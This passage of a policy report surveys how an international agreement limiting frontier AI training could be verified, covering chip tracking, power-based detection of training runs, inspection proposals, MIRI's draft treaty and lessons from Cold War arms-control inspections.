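| Inspectors counting chips at declared sites | Under 1 year |
| Satellite searches for large sites | Under 1 year |
| Continuous monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a site | Under 2 years |
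| Seals, cameras or packaging that reveal tampering with chips | 1–5 years |
| Chips that report their location | 2–4 years |
| Secure monitoring device attached to existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, then about 1 year to make and install |
| New AI chips with strong built-in security | 3–5 years |

Governments could therefore have the simpler methods running within a year or two of deciding to use them. No government has yet set up an international register of AI chips or begun counting a rival's chips.

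Work on location reporting has advanced furthest, because the US government wants it for export controls. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 1,000 kilometres away. The method can therefore show only the rough area a chip is in. It also relies on a secret key inside the chip to prove which chip is answering, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a capable state.

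The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared timed signals with other ways of locating a chip, including physical, postal and video inspections and stock-management software. According to Tavenner, only timed signals and physical inspections met CSET's standards, which included accuracy and security. CSET simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections found no more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them. But CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that policymakers have neglected. It expects the checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, and recommends following up those leads with inspections.

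The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require such checks on exported chips. A House committee passed a version in March 2026, which is quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that shows whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department could choose timed signals, periodic audits or something else. Rehman argues that audits should instead be random or at very short notice, since a company that knows the date can prepare.

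In November the bill was one of three chip-security measures Congress might add to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

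If the bill becomes law, it will test location checks on a large scale. It would not replace a treaty, however, because it covers only chips in foreign countries. The checks would not help China monitor the far larger number in American data centres, or help the United States monitor chips that China made itself.

### What the chips are doing

Inspectors cannot tell from the chips' location alone whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, but the site's electricity use can help. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results before the next step, so power use rises and falls in a regular cycle, roughly once a second. Customers' requests arrive at random, so serving them produces a much less regular pattern.

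Researchers published three tests of this idea in the autumn of 2026.

| Test | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| September | Current drawn by one real chip | 97% accuracy in telling training, serving and non-AI work apart |
| October | Simulated power use of a whole data centre | Found at least 96% of undisguised training |
| November | Current drawn by one real chip, compared with recordings of its permitted work | Flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training |

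*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a September experiment in which a sensor clamped around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 recorded the chip running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Chips also report their own power use, but the owner's software reads those figures and could falsify them, whereas an inspector can own and guard an external sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways. Their improved detector caught at least 99% of it in three cases. In the fourth, it caught only 48–88% until they added another test, which raised the figure to at least 98%.

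Inspectors may not get a sensor onto every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter for a whole data centre would be enough. They found that a modest meter taking two readings a second could detect undisguised training within five minutes. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of disguised runs. However, the power readings were simulated, and other equipment with a similar cycle could trigger the detector.

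In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of an H200 doing only its permitted work and trained a detector to flag anything that looked different. He therefore didn't have to predict every way of disguising forbidden training. The detector found all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among permitted work on the test day, typically within three seconds. If the recordings leave out a permitted task, the detector raises constant false alarms, which inspectors would at least notice. But if the operator has corrupted the recordings, it can miss forbidden training while appearing to work normally.

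False alarms could also become a problem at scale. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could choose to respond only when thousands of chips triggered alarms at once, as they would in a large training run, but nobody has yet tested such a rule on a real cluster.

The disguises made training less efficient, though perhaps not by enough to deter cheating. Those that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%. The one that worked best against Kimpson and colleagues' meter required 93–267% more compute in small experiments. A cheater would therefore need up to about four times the usual time or number of chips. Scher and Thiergart think verification should aim to make a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long, because a government might spend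 billions of dollars on evading a treaty. They also think weaker measures can still help in combination.

Another proposal is to make training impractical, so that inspectors would not have to watch for it. In a large training run, the chips must constantly exchange huge amounts of data about changes to the model, whereas a chip answering a customer sends out only a little text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers, but they could not work together efficiently on a big model. Engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The limits might be too strict for services that produce images or video, and new training methods that need less communication could defeat them.

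Security features inside the chips could in theory give the fullest record of what the chips had done, since other methods rely on inference from outside the chips. But security researchers have repeatedly broken such features. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own versions and a rival's. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip is made. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so both reports favour attaching separate monitoring devices first.

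### Whether the result matches the declaration

A company that declares a permitted training run must show that it did what it described. Inspectors could ask for the code, the data and saved copies of the unfinished model, then rerun a few stages chosen at random to see whether they get nearly the same result. They would then add up the computing time for all the declared work and check whether the company had enough left for a forbidden run.

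Repeating the work requires a data centre that both sides trust, and none exists. The inspecting country must know that the computers have not been rigged, and the inspected country must know that its models will not leak. Researchers also have to allow for results that differ slightly each time the same program runs, and to detect records faked to pass the test.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would stop a company from rewriting its records later. The device would sit on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world and calculate a hash of everything that passed through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data itself. Inspectors would keep the hashes, and the company would keep the data. If inspectors later asked about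 a record, the company would have to produce data that matched the hash, inside a secure facility that reported only whether the record complied.

Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and they check *k*, their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks would give them a 96% chance.

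The device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration unit to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device should make it hard to get a secretly trained model out through the monitored cables, though it would not prevent the training itself. Guards would have to control every other way out of the building.

Interviews and whistleblowers could reveal what instruments miss. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of revealing a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would do so. With 30 people, the chance falls to 26%. Violations therefore become less likely to be revealed as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people need to know what a laboratory is doing. In practice, a government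 would choose loyal people and watch them, so the real chances could be much lower.

All these checks apply only to sites inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring declared chips cannot rule out research in a secret data centre, or training there with the resulting methods. A cheater might also do its research in secret and then use the improved methods in a permitted training run at a declared site. Inspectors have some chance of catching that by looking for undeclared techniques.

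### Why a compute limit wears out

A treaty would limit compute because inspectors can count chips, but the danger comes from what a model can do, and the link between compute and capability keeps changing.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement halves every *h* years, a capability that now takes *C* operations will fall below a limit of *L* after

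*h* × log<sub>2</sub>(*C*/*L*) years.

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, four times the limit in the example, and the requirement halves every year. After two years, a developer could reach that capability without declaring anything. A treaty that slowed research would slow this decline, but the rate is hard to predict because one good idea can cut the requirement sharply.

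Developers also make models more capable by training them further and by letting finished models use more computation on each question. A treaty could count the further training towards the limit, but a limit on training would not restrict how a country runs its finished models.

Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up. They would then have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres, including many that belong to universities and ordinary companies. The RAND paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes methods meant for thousands of chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s working for two months could perform about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the methods were not designed to verify a limit much below that.

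The RAND team concluded that no fixed limit on compute or capability is likely to hold indefinitely. On this view, a compute threshold can only delay a dangerous capability by some years. The team sees verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while countries prepare defences against capabilities that will eventually spread. Countries that needed more time could also restrict chip production and large experiments with algorithms, at greater cost.

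### MIRI's draft agreement

Researchers at MIRI accept that restricting compute alone would not work for long, and have drafted an agreement that also restricts research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to postpone superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely. The researchers think this could take decades, and that the risk of human extinction is high enough to justify the delay. The agreement would allow training depending on how much compute it uses, with the following suggested limits.

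| Compute used in training | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Allowed without approval | 16 H100s take about two weeks to reach the upper limit |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring | 1,000 H100s take about 23 days to reach the upper limit |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden | Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

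The upper limit is one-hundredth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. It would forbid anyone to repeat GPT-4's training, let alone train a current frontier model. People could keep using existing AI models, and developers could continue specialised work such as self-driving cars.

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council that other powerful states could join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, others might catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to recruit every country, offering security and access to AI for permitted uses. It would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out and respond to violations, starting with measures such as sanctions.

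Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence services and police would use sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to look for existing chips. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, but secure monitoring hardware could later reduce the need for visits.

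The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Approved training runs could use only approved methods. If inspectors found a new algorithm in one, they would treat it as evidence of forbidden research.

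The restrictions would end when the danger had passed. The draft suggests keeping them until researchers have spent years successfully making AI systems do what people intend, experts agree that the methods would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place.

Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that progress in AI would weaken it. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will. Their technical claim depends heavily on finding the chips that already exist, which could be hard, judging by the smuggling estimate. Missing chips matter more under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> than under a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>, because a cheater would need far fewer of them. The rule about groups of 16 chips is meant to deal with this, but it would bring many small laboratories and businesses under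 international inspection.

Research would be even harder to monitor than training, because a large training run needs chips and power, while a new algorithm may begin with a small experiment. The draft would also leave today's models in use, which are much better at AI research than those available when Scher and colleagues wrote it in November 2025. With their help, a small secret team could do more than the draft's estimate of the number of skilled people suggests.

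### Could inspectors manage without new technology?

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, think governments could verify a slowdown with the tools they already have. Their AI Frontiers article proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, a method they call whole-lab inspection. Inspectors could read but not change internal messages, work logs, code and records of how the company uses its chips, and AI systems would help them search this material. They could also walk around the data centres and question employees.

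Inspectors with this access could check for violations that a power meter cannot detect. They could see whether a company had set AI agents to design a new model, how much computing power the agents used and how long they worked without supervision. They could also examine the data for further training, and allow a company to improve a model's resistance to misuse but not its programming ability. A government could therefore limit further training that a compute threshold does not cover.

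Scher and Thiergart, who are more cautious, give the proposal some support because they also think that physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. A secret run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations inside a known company would occupy thousands of chips for months, leave gaps in the records and require many people to lie. If inspectors got the promised access, they would probably have a good chance of discovering it.

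Inspectors would be much less likely to discover a separate government programme at another site. Choussat and Khoja would look for one by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips at declared projects, then checking satellite images and electricity use. This assumes that the makers keep honest records and that investigators can trace most of the chips already sold. Chinese factories would also have to share their records. Inspectors might notice that leading researchers had disappeared from their usual jobs, but a government could give a plausible reason.

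Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors once counted warheads at each other's bases, despite deep distrust. Those inspectors counted a limited number of objects under detailed rules. AI inspectors would have to do something like reading weapons designers' messages and judging whether an experiment might lead to a better bomb, neither of which the warhead inspectors did. They would have to do this in companies that run huge numbers of experiments and change their methods constantly.

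The article reports no trial of whole-lab inspection, so nobody knows how many inspectors a large company would need, how often they would miss a violation or how many innocent projects they would interrupt. It is also unclear whether inspectors could rely on the company's own logs, or on an AI system to search those logs, if a government wanted to deceive them. An American company could test part of this without a treaty by asking a few employees to hide a harmless training run and seeing whether outside inspectors found it. Finding an undeclared data centre in another country would be a much harder test, and a company could not arrange it alone.

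## Why states resist the inspections that would reassure their rivals

An inspector looking for a secret training run may also learn how a company builds its models or which data centres the army uses. Governments have often refused inspections for similar reasons, sometimes when they had no forbidden weapons to hide. A state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying without revealing so much that it endangers itself. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

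### When access makes a rival stronger

Their condition for a deal without inspectors, described earlier, is that the watching state can detect cheating often enough with its own spies and satellites. If it can't, the other state can open up by admitting inspectors, allowing surveillance flights or reporting what it is doing. Openness raises τ, the chance of detection, but it may also show the watching state which bases to bomb, which weapons work badly or whom to recruit as an agent, and so improve that state's prospects in a war or an arms race.

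A deal with inspections therefore has to meet two requirements. The first is the earlier condition, with the higher τ that inspections provide and with S and G adjusted for their effect on a conflict. The second concerns security:

1 + δA − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | What the watching state would get from a conflict after seeing inside the other | 11 without inspections, more with them |
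| N | What the inspected state would get once newly armed | 16 |
| C | What the inspected state would get with no deal | 4 |
| 1/(1 − δ) | Everything the two states have to divide, now and later | 20 |

The watching state can always attack the state it has inspected, and the inspected state can always expel the inspectors and arm openly. The left-hand side is the sum of what the two states would get from these options. The 1 is the value of the current round, which they still share because neither option brings any gain until the next round. If the total is more than everything they have to divide, no way of dividing it can make both states prefer the deal.

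A can be at most about 15 with the invented values in the table and the same δ, λ and k as before. Inspections can therefore improve the watching state's prospects by about 4 units before the deal becomes unsafe. Suppose the inspected state loses whatever the watching state gains, and that spies alone would detect 5% of cheating. Whether a deal is possible then depends on how much more cheating inspections detect for each unit the watching state gains.

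| Units given away | Required τ | τ if each unit buys 6 percentage points | τ if each unit buys 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The deal works with moderate access at 6 points per unit, but at 2 points no level of access is both revealing enough and safe enough. The required τ rises with access because greater access leads the watching state to expect to do better in a conflict, so it offers less for the other state's compliance.

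Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. But they assume that arming is a cost and a deal is a pure saving, whereas the earlier example included profits from AI. Protecting secrets would make an AI agreement easier to reach but would not guarantee one.

The severity of the trade-off depends on how many places inspectors have to visit and what else they would find there. Inspectors could check a ban on producing bomb material by watching a few large, slow plants. If the ban were on turning the material into weapons, they might have to search many military bases for a small, quick activity that looks like ordinary explosives testing. Negotiators can also adjust the terms of access. AMC Insights scores 31 arms-control agreements on six features, including how deep inspectors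 can go, whether they are independent of the parties, and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request.

### Iraq after 1991

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check that it did. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing the inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely because it believed the programmes had continued.

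Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections to protect his own life. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived there. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. In recordings captured after the invasion, senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

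A government that refuses access to protect an unrelated secret behaves just like one that is cheating. Washington mostly took the obstruction as proof of guilt, although some intelligence analysts suggested the other explanation. The model has no false alarms, so it leaves out the danger of mistaking secrecy for cheating.

Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. That is hard to know, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998 and he had reason to doubt that even full compliance would change it. The record of which sites he closed supports much better the narrower claim that he feared what inspectors would learn.

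### Warships and armies between the world wars

The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the great powers' large warships without inspections. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns.

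The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A country with conscription had a large reserve of trained men, and a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. France insisted on inspections, which had worked reasonably well in defeated Germany.

Britain refused inspections, which Germany could not do. Its military stocks had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want foreigners to discover the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France if Germany attacked, and inspections would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to keep that promise. American officials worried that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

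These governments were hiding weakness. A country that has fallen behind in AI may likewise resist inspection as firmly as the leader, because its rivals might be deterred by a capability they wrongly think it has.

Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the powers could also have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies might then have been able to check compliance without inspectors, but everyone would have had to do without cars and lorries. A limit on all frontier AI training is a milder version of the same trade-off.

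### How the superpowers came to accept inspectors

American officials recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. A CIA report of 1951 said that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons, but would also reveal more American secrets. It recommended limiting inspections, even though the United States had no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. As Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the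 atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed underground tests, which were the kind that required inspections.

Science could not have settled whether three inspections or seven were enough. Daley relies here on Nancy Gallagher, who argues in her history of nuclear verification that "adequate" verification is a political judgement about how much risk to accept. Scientists knew that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. How much this would help a cheater depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and other signs of the work. Opponents of a ban assumed that muffling would be easy and treated any remaining chance of cheating as decisive. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what a cheater would lose if caught.

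Satellites then let the superpowers avoid the problem for a while. The 1972 SALT I agreements limited weapons that each side could count from space. The parties relied on national technical means, such as satellites and sensors that a state uses without its rival's cooperation, and promised not to interfere with them. This revealed little extra because the satellites would have been operating anyway.

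Even this method needed some secrecy. The political scientist Jane Vaynman writes in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that in 1979 the United States feared the Soviet Union had obtained details of American spy satellites and could use that information to hide weapons better. Leading members of Congress asked whether national technical means would still be good enough to monitor the next treaty, SALT II.

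Satellites could not adequately monitor the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were smaller than those in silos, and crews could move them at night on mobile launchers. According to Coe and Vaynman, in the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, believing that the Americans wanted to study its other weapons. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

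In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for much less. They proposed thoroughly inspecting a single missile factory, using a sensor to show whether each departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. They knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations but thought they would detect enough.

The resulting treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991. American inspectors were stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors outside a plant in Utah. *If you can't trust then verify* reports that the Americans could X-ray any container big enough to hold a banned missile, and that inspectors stayed outside the Russian factory for two decades. Fujimoto and Benz note that inspectors at former missile bases used a neutron detector that could tell one type of missile from another with little disruption.

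The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, START I and New START, extended inspections to long-range weapons.

| Agreement | Main limit | How the parties checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No nuclear tests except underground | Each side's own sensors and intelligence |
| SALT I, 1972 | Freeze on long-range missile launchers | National technical means |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, falling to 10, and continuous monitoring of one factory in each country |
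| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules | A dozen kinds of inspection, plus exchanges of data |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side |

The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. The inspections never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Rakotoarimanga (2026) notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that this ended the last binding arrangement for transparency about the two countries' long-range nuclear forces.

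### What had changed by 1987

The Soviet Union accepted inspectors partly because the American proposal was narrower, and partly because Soviet leaders had changed their minds about what they needed to hide. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, explain that earlier leaders feared military espionage and worried that openness to Western audiences would make their own citizens doubt the Soviet system. In the mid-1980s the leadership decided it needed less secrecy. Memoirs and Politburo records cited by Coe and Vaynman show that political leaders had come to see the army's objections mainly as an attempt to cover up waste and incompetence. Inspections would embarrass the generals but hardly affect the balance of power.

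Joint experiments also helped in the related talks on nuclear testing by giving the two governments a better idea of what their instruments could measure.

Mikhail Gorbachev's new view of secrecy may have come partly from his wish for a treaty. He wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West, and a leader who wants a treaty may judge its risks more leniently. But negotiators were still arguing about inspections in the last stages of the talks, after they had settled the limits themselves, which suggests that the trade-off was a real obstacle and more than an excuse. The stakes were high in the arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied, which account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but we can't tell from that figure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

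The Soviet change of mind is encouraging for AI because it shows that a government's idea of what it must hide can change within a few years, without new technology. But it would be hard to repeat on purpose, because no American proposal could have produced it by itself.

### The biological weapons protocol

Biology resembles AI more than missiles do, because ordinary companies own most of the relevant equipment. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it.

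In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant sites and accept visits to them. The talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it would not catch cheaters and would put confidential business information and national security at risk.

Daley attributes the failure to disputes over export controls and research on defences against biological weapons, as well as to companies' trade secrets. Defensive research was particularly awkward because scientists may need to handle dangerous organisms to develop protection against them. An inspector could therefore see a country's weak points and still not know whether the work was legal. Some AI research has the same problem. A team testing whether a model can break into computer networks may be making it safer or developing a weapon, and the results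 would be useful to an enemy either way.

### What a data centre would give away

To check whether a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how it connects them, how busy they are and what they are running. Daley points out that the answers could also reveal which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

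Model weights make the problem worse because they can be copied. An American inspector who saw a Soviet missile leave a factory could not take it home, but an inspector who found a way into a laboratory's network might be able to copy its best model. The inspector's government would then have the capability that the agreement was meant to control. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, access could greatly increase A.

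Coe and Vaynman found that during the Cold War the United States generally favoured inspections because so much about it was already public, while the more closed Soviet Union resisted them. China has the same reason to resist today. But the United States could now object too, because American companies have the most capable AI models, which gives it more valuable technical secrets to lose than it had when it was negotiating over missiles of roughly equal quality.

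States would lose nothing by revealing some information, because outsiders can already see it. Vaynman argues that once commercial satellites have photographed a base, inspectors cannot give away its location. The same applies to the location and approximate size of a big data centre. A treaty could safely begin with this kind of information.

### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

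Better instruments should help because they let inspectors learn more about compliance from less access. But Daley argues that in AI they could also leave less room for a deal. His example is an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let monitors confirm them. He assumes that both countries want warning of what the other is doing, which is most likely if neither expects a small lead to last.

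If China agreed to report regularly on how its chips were being used, it might soon decide to report less, because American analysts could use the reports for more than checking its declarations. The timing of the reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps might show how often its chips fail. If the analysts combined the reports with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and scientific papers, they might work out when the next model was due. They could also store everything and study it again with better AI systems a few years later.

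With less information, the United States is less sure that China is complying. Better AI analysis can recover some of the lost certainty, but it also makes it harder for China to know what the remaining reports reveal. China therefore judges every request by the worst that could follow from it. American opponents of the agreement point to the uncertainty and say the checks are inadequate. To win them over, the administration asks for more access, which revives China's original fear. The same can happen with the roles reversed.

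Daley combines Coe and Vaynman's trade-off with Gallagher's point about adequacy. Each step in his argument has a precedent, but he does not measure how strong any of them would be for AI, and the loop does not necessarily reduce the room for a deal. In the numerical example, better analysis increases both how much the watching state can detect from each piece of access and how much advantage it gains. The room for a deal shrinks only if the second effect is larger.

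Vaynman similarly judged in 2021 that using AI to monitor agreements would make them less likely overall, mainly because governments would keep their algorithms secret and nobody could be sure what the algorithms would extract. But she thought small satellites would make agreements more likely, since they can observe a state from outside without its permission. AI that searches satellite images for hidden data centres might have the same benefit. Daley's argument is strongest for information that a state has to hand over.

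He proposes monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from all other information, a property he calls filterability. Filterability develops Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control, in which the inspected state can limit what a monitor collects and check afterwards that the limit held. Human inspectors meet this standard poorly, because the host can decide where they go and confiscate their notes but can't stop them looking around or find out what they remember. A camera meets it better, because the host can fix its direction and resolution. An old, familiar camera may be better than an advanced one, because both sides know exactly what it can record.

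Daley would have experts test how much information each method leaks, including when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. The inspected state would get records of what monitors had collected, kept and passed on. He would also have specialists from both sides try to defeat the system under agreed conditions, so that later demands for more access would have to rest on test results. Scientists from many countries spent two decades on comparable work before governments concluded a complete nuclear test ban in 1996. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, and he expects his measures to slow the loop but not end it.

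### Proving compliance without showing the secret

Nuclear researchers have worked on this problem for decades because inspectors may need to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a device that shoots neutrons at an object and counts those that arrive at chosen energies. The inspector receives only the counts, because a full spectrum would contain too much data for anyone to easily prove it was free of secrets. The researchers built the whole measuring chain without software or programmable parts, which leaves fewer places for either side to hide a trick. It was the first physical demonstration of such a chain. Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have worked on a related approach, which provides some shared expertise to build on.

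A warhead inspector can simply check whether one object matches another that both sides accept as genuine, but an AI inspector has to determine whether a data centre full of changing programs did anything forbidden over several months. Several recent designs are meant to let inspectors do this while disclosing very little.

The most ambitious proposals use zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could in principle prove that a training run used less than a set amount of compute while keeping the model, data and code secret. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose one proof at the start of training, more at each step, and others showing that the run still follows agreed rules. They estimate that a usable prototype would take about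 three years and slow training by less than 10%, but they also list 13 unsolved problems. In an earlier analysis cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Yonadav Shavit found such proofs too inefficient for large-scale training and suggested using a neutral computing cluster instead.

Even a perfect proof can reveal a secret if the statement it proves is too detailed. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that if only one possible system fits the public description, anyone who can check the proof could in principle reconstruct that system. A treaty that made a company prove exactly how it had trained a model would therefore fail to keep the training method secret. Negotiators would need to choose questions whose answers tell a rival nothing useful beyond whether the company has complied.

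Inspectors could also check only for a feature that separates permitted work from forbidden work. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that the work of serving customers naturally splits into separate compartments, while frontier training cannot be split this way. Inspectors could then check that a data centre's work was compartmentalized without learning what the work was.

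*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) uses an AI auditor as a go-between, which reads the confidential material and answers the inspectors' questions with only "true" or "false". A limit on the number of questions restricts what a dishonest inspector could extract to about 80 bits per session, or ten characters of ordinary text. At that rate, copying a trillion-byte model would take a hundred billion sessions, but a single bit could reveal that a site works for an intelligence agency. One version of the design also requires the inspected organisation to entrust some of its data to the company that runs the auditor. An American or Chinese laboratory would be very unlikely to agree to this if that company were in the other country.

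*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) assumes that each side is a hostile government with the best hackers in the world. The proposed system would use hashes, like the device described earlier, and the data would never leave the site, even encrypted. Computers made by each side would separately repeat a random sample of the calculations, so neither side would have to trust the other's chips. These computers would release an answer only in a format agreed beforehand. Other sensors, monitoring for secret radio or sound signals, could send the inspectors only an alarm.

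Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He presents it as a draft for others to attack and leaves some difficult questions open, including how to tell a deliberate violation from a technical fault when the records do not match. To find out, the company might have to reveal more, so the two sides would need to agree in advance on how far an investigation could go.

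These designs have shown that several narrow questions about AI can be answered while disclosing little else. Daley cites a method that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but stresses that this does not show the method would work for a whole treaty against a determined government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reaches a similar view of the security features in commercial chips, which can produce signed records of the chips' work. The gap between the security that cloud customers need and the security that would resist a state with physical access to the chips is narrowing but still substantial.

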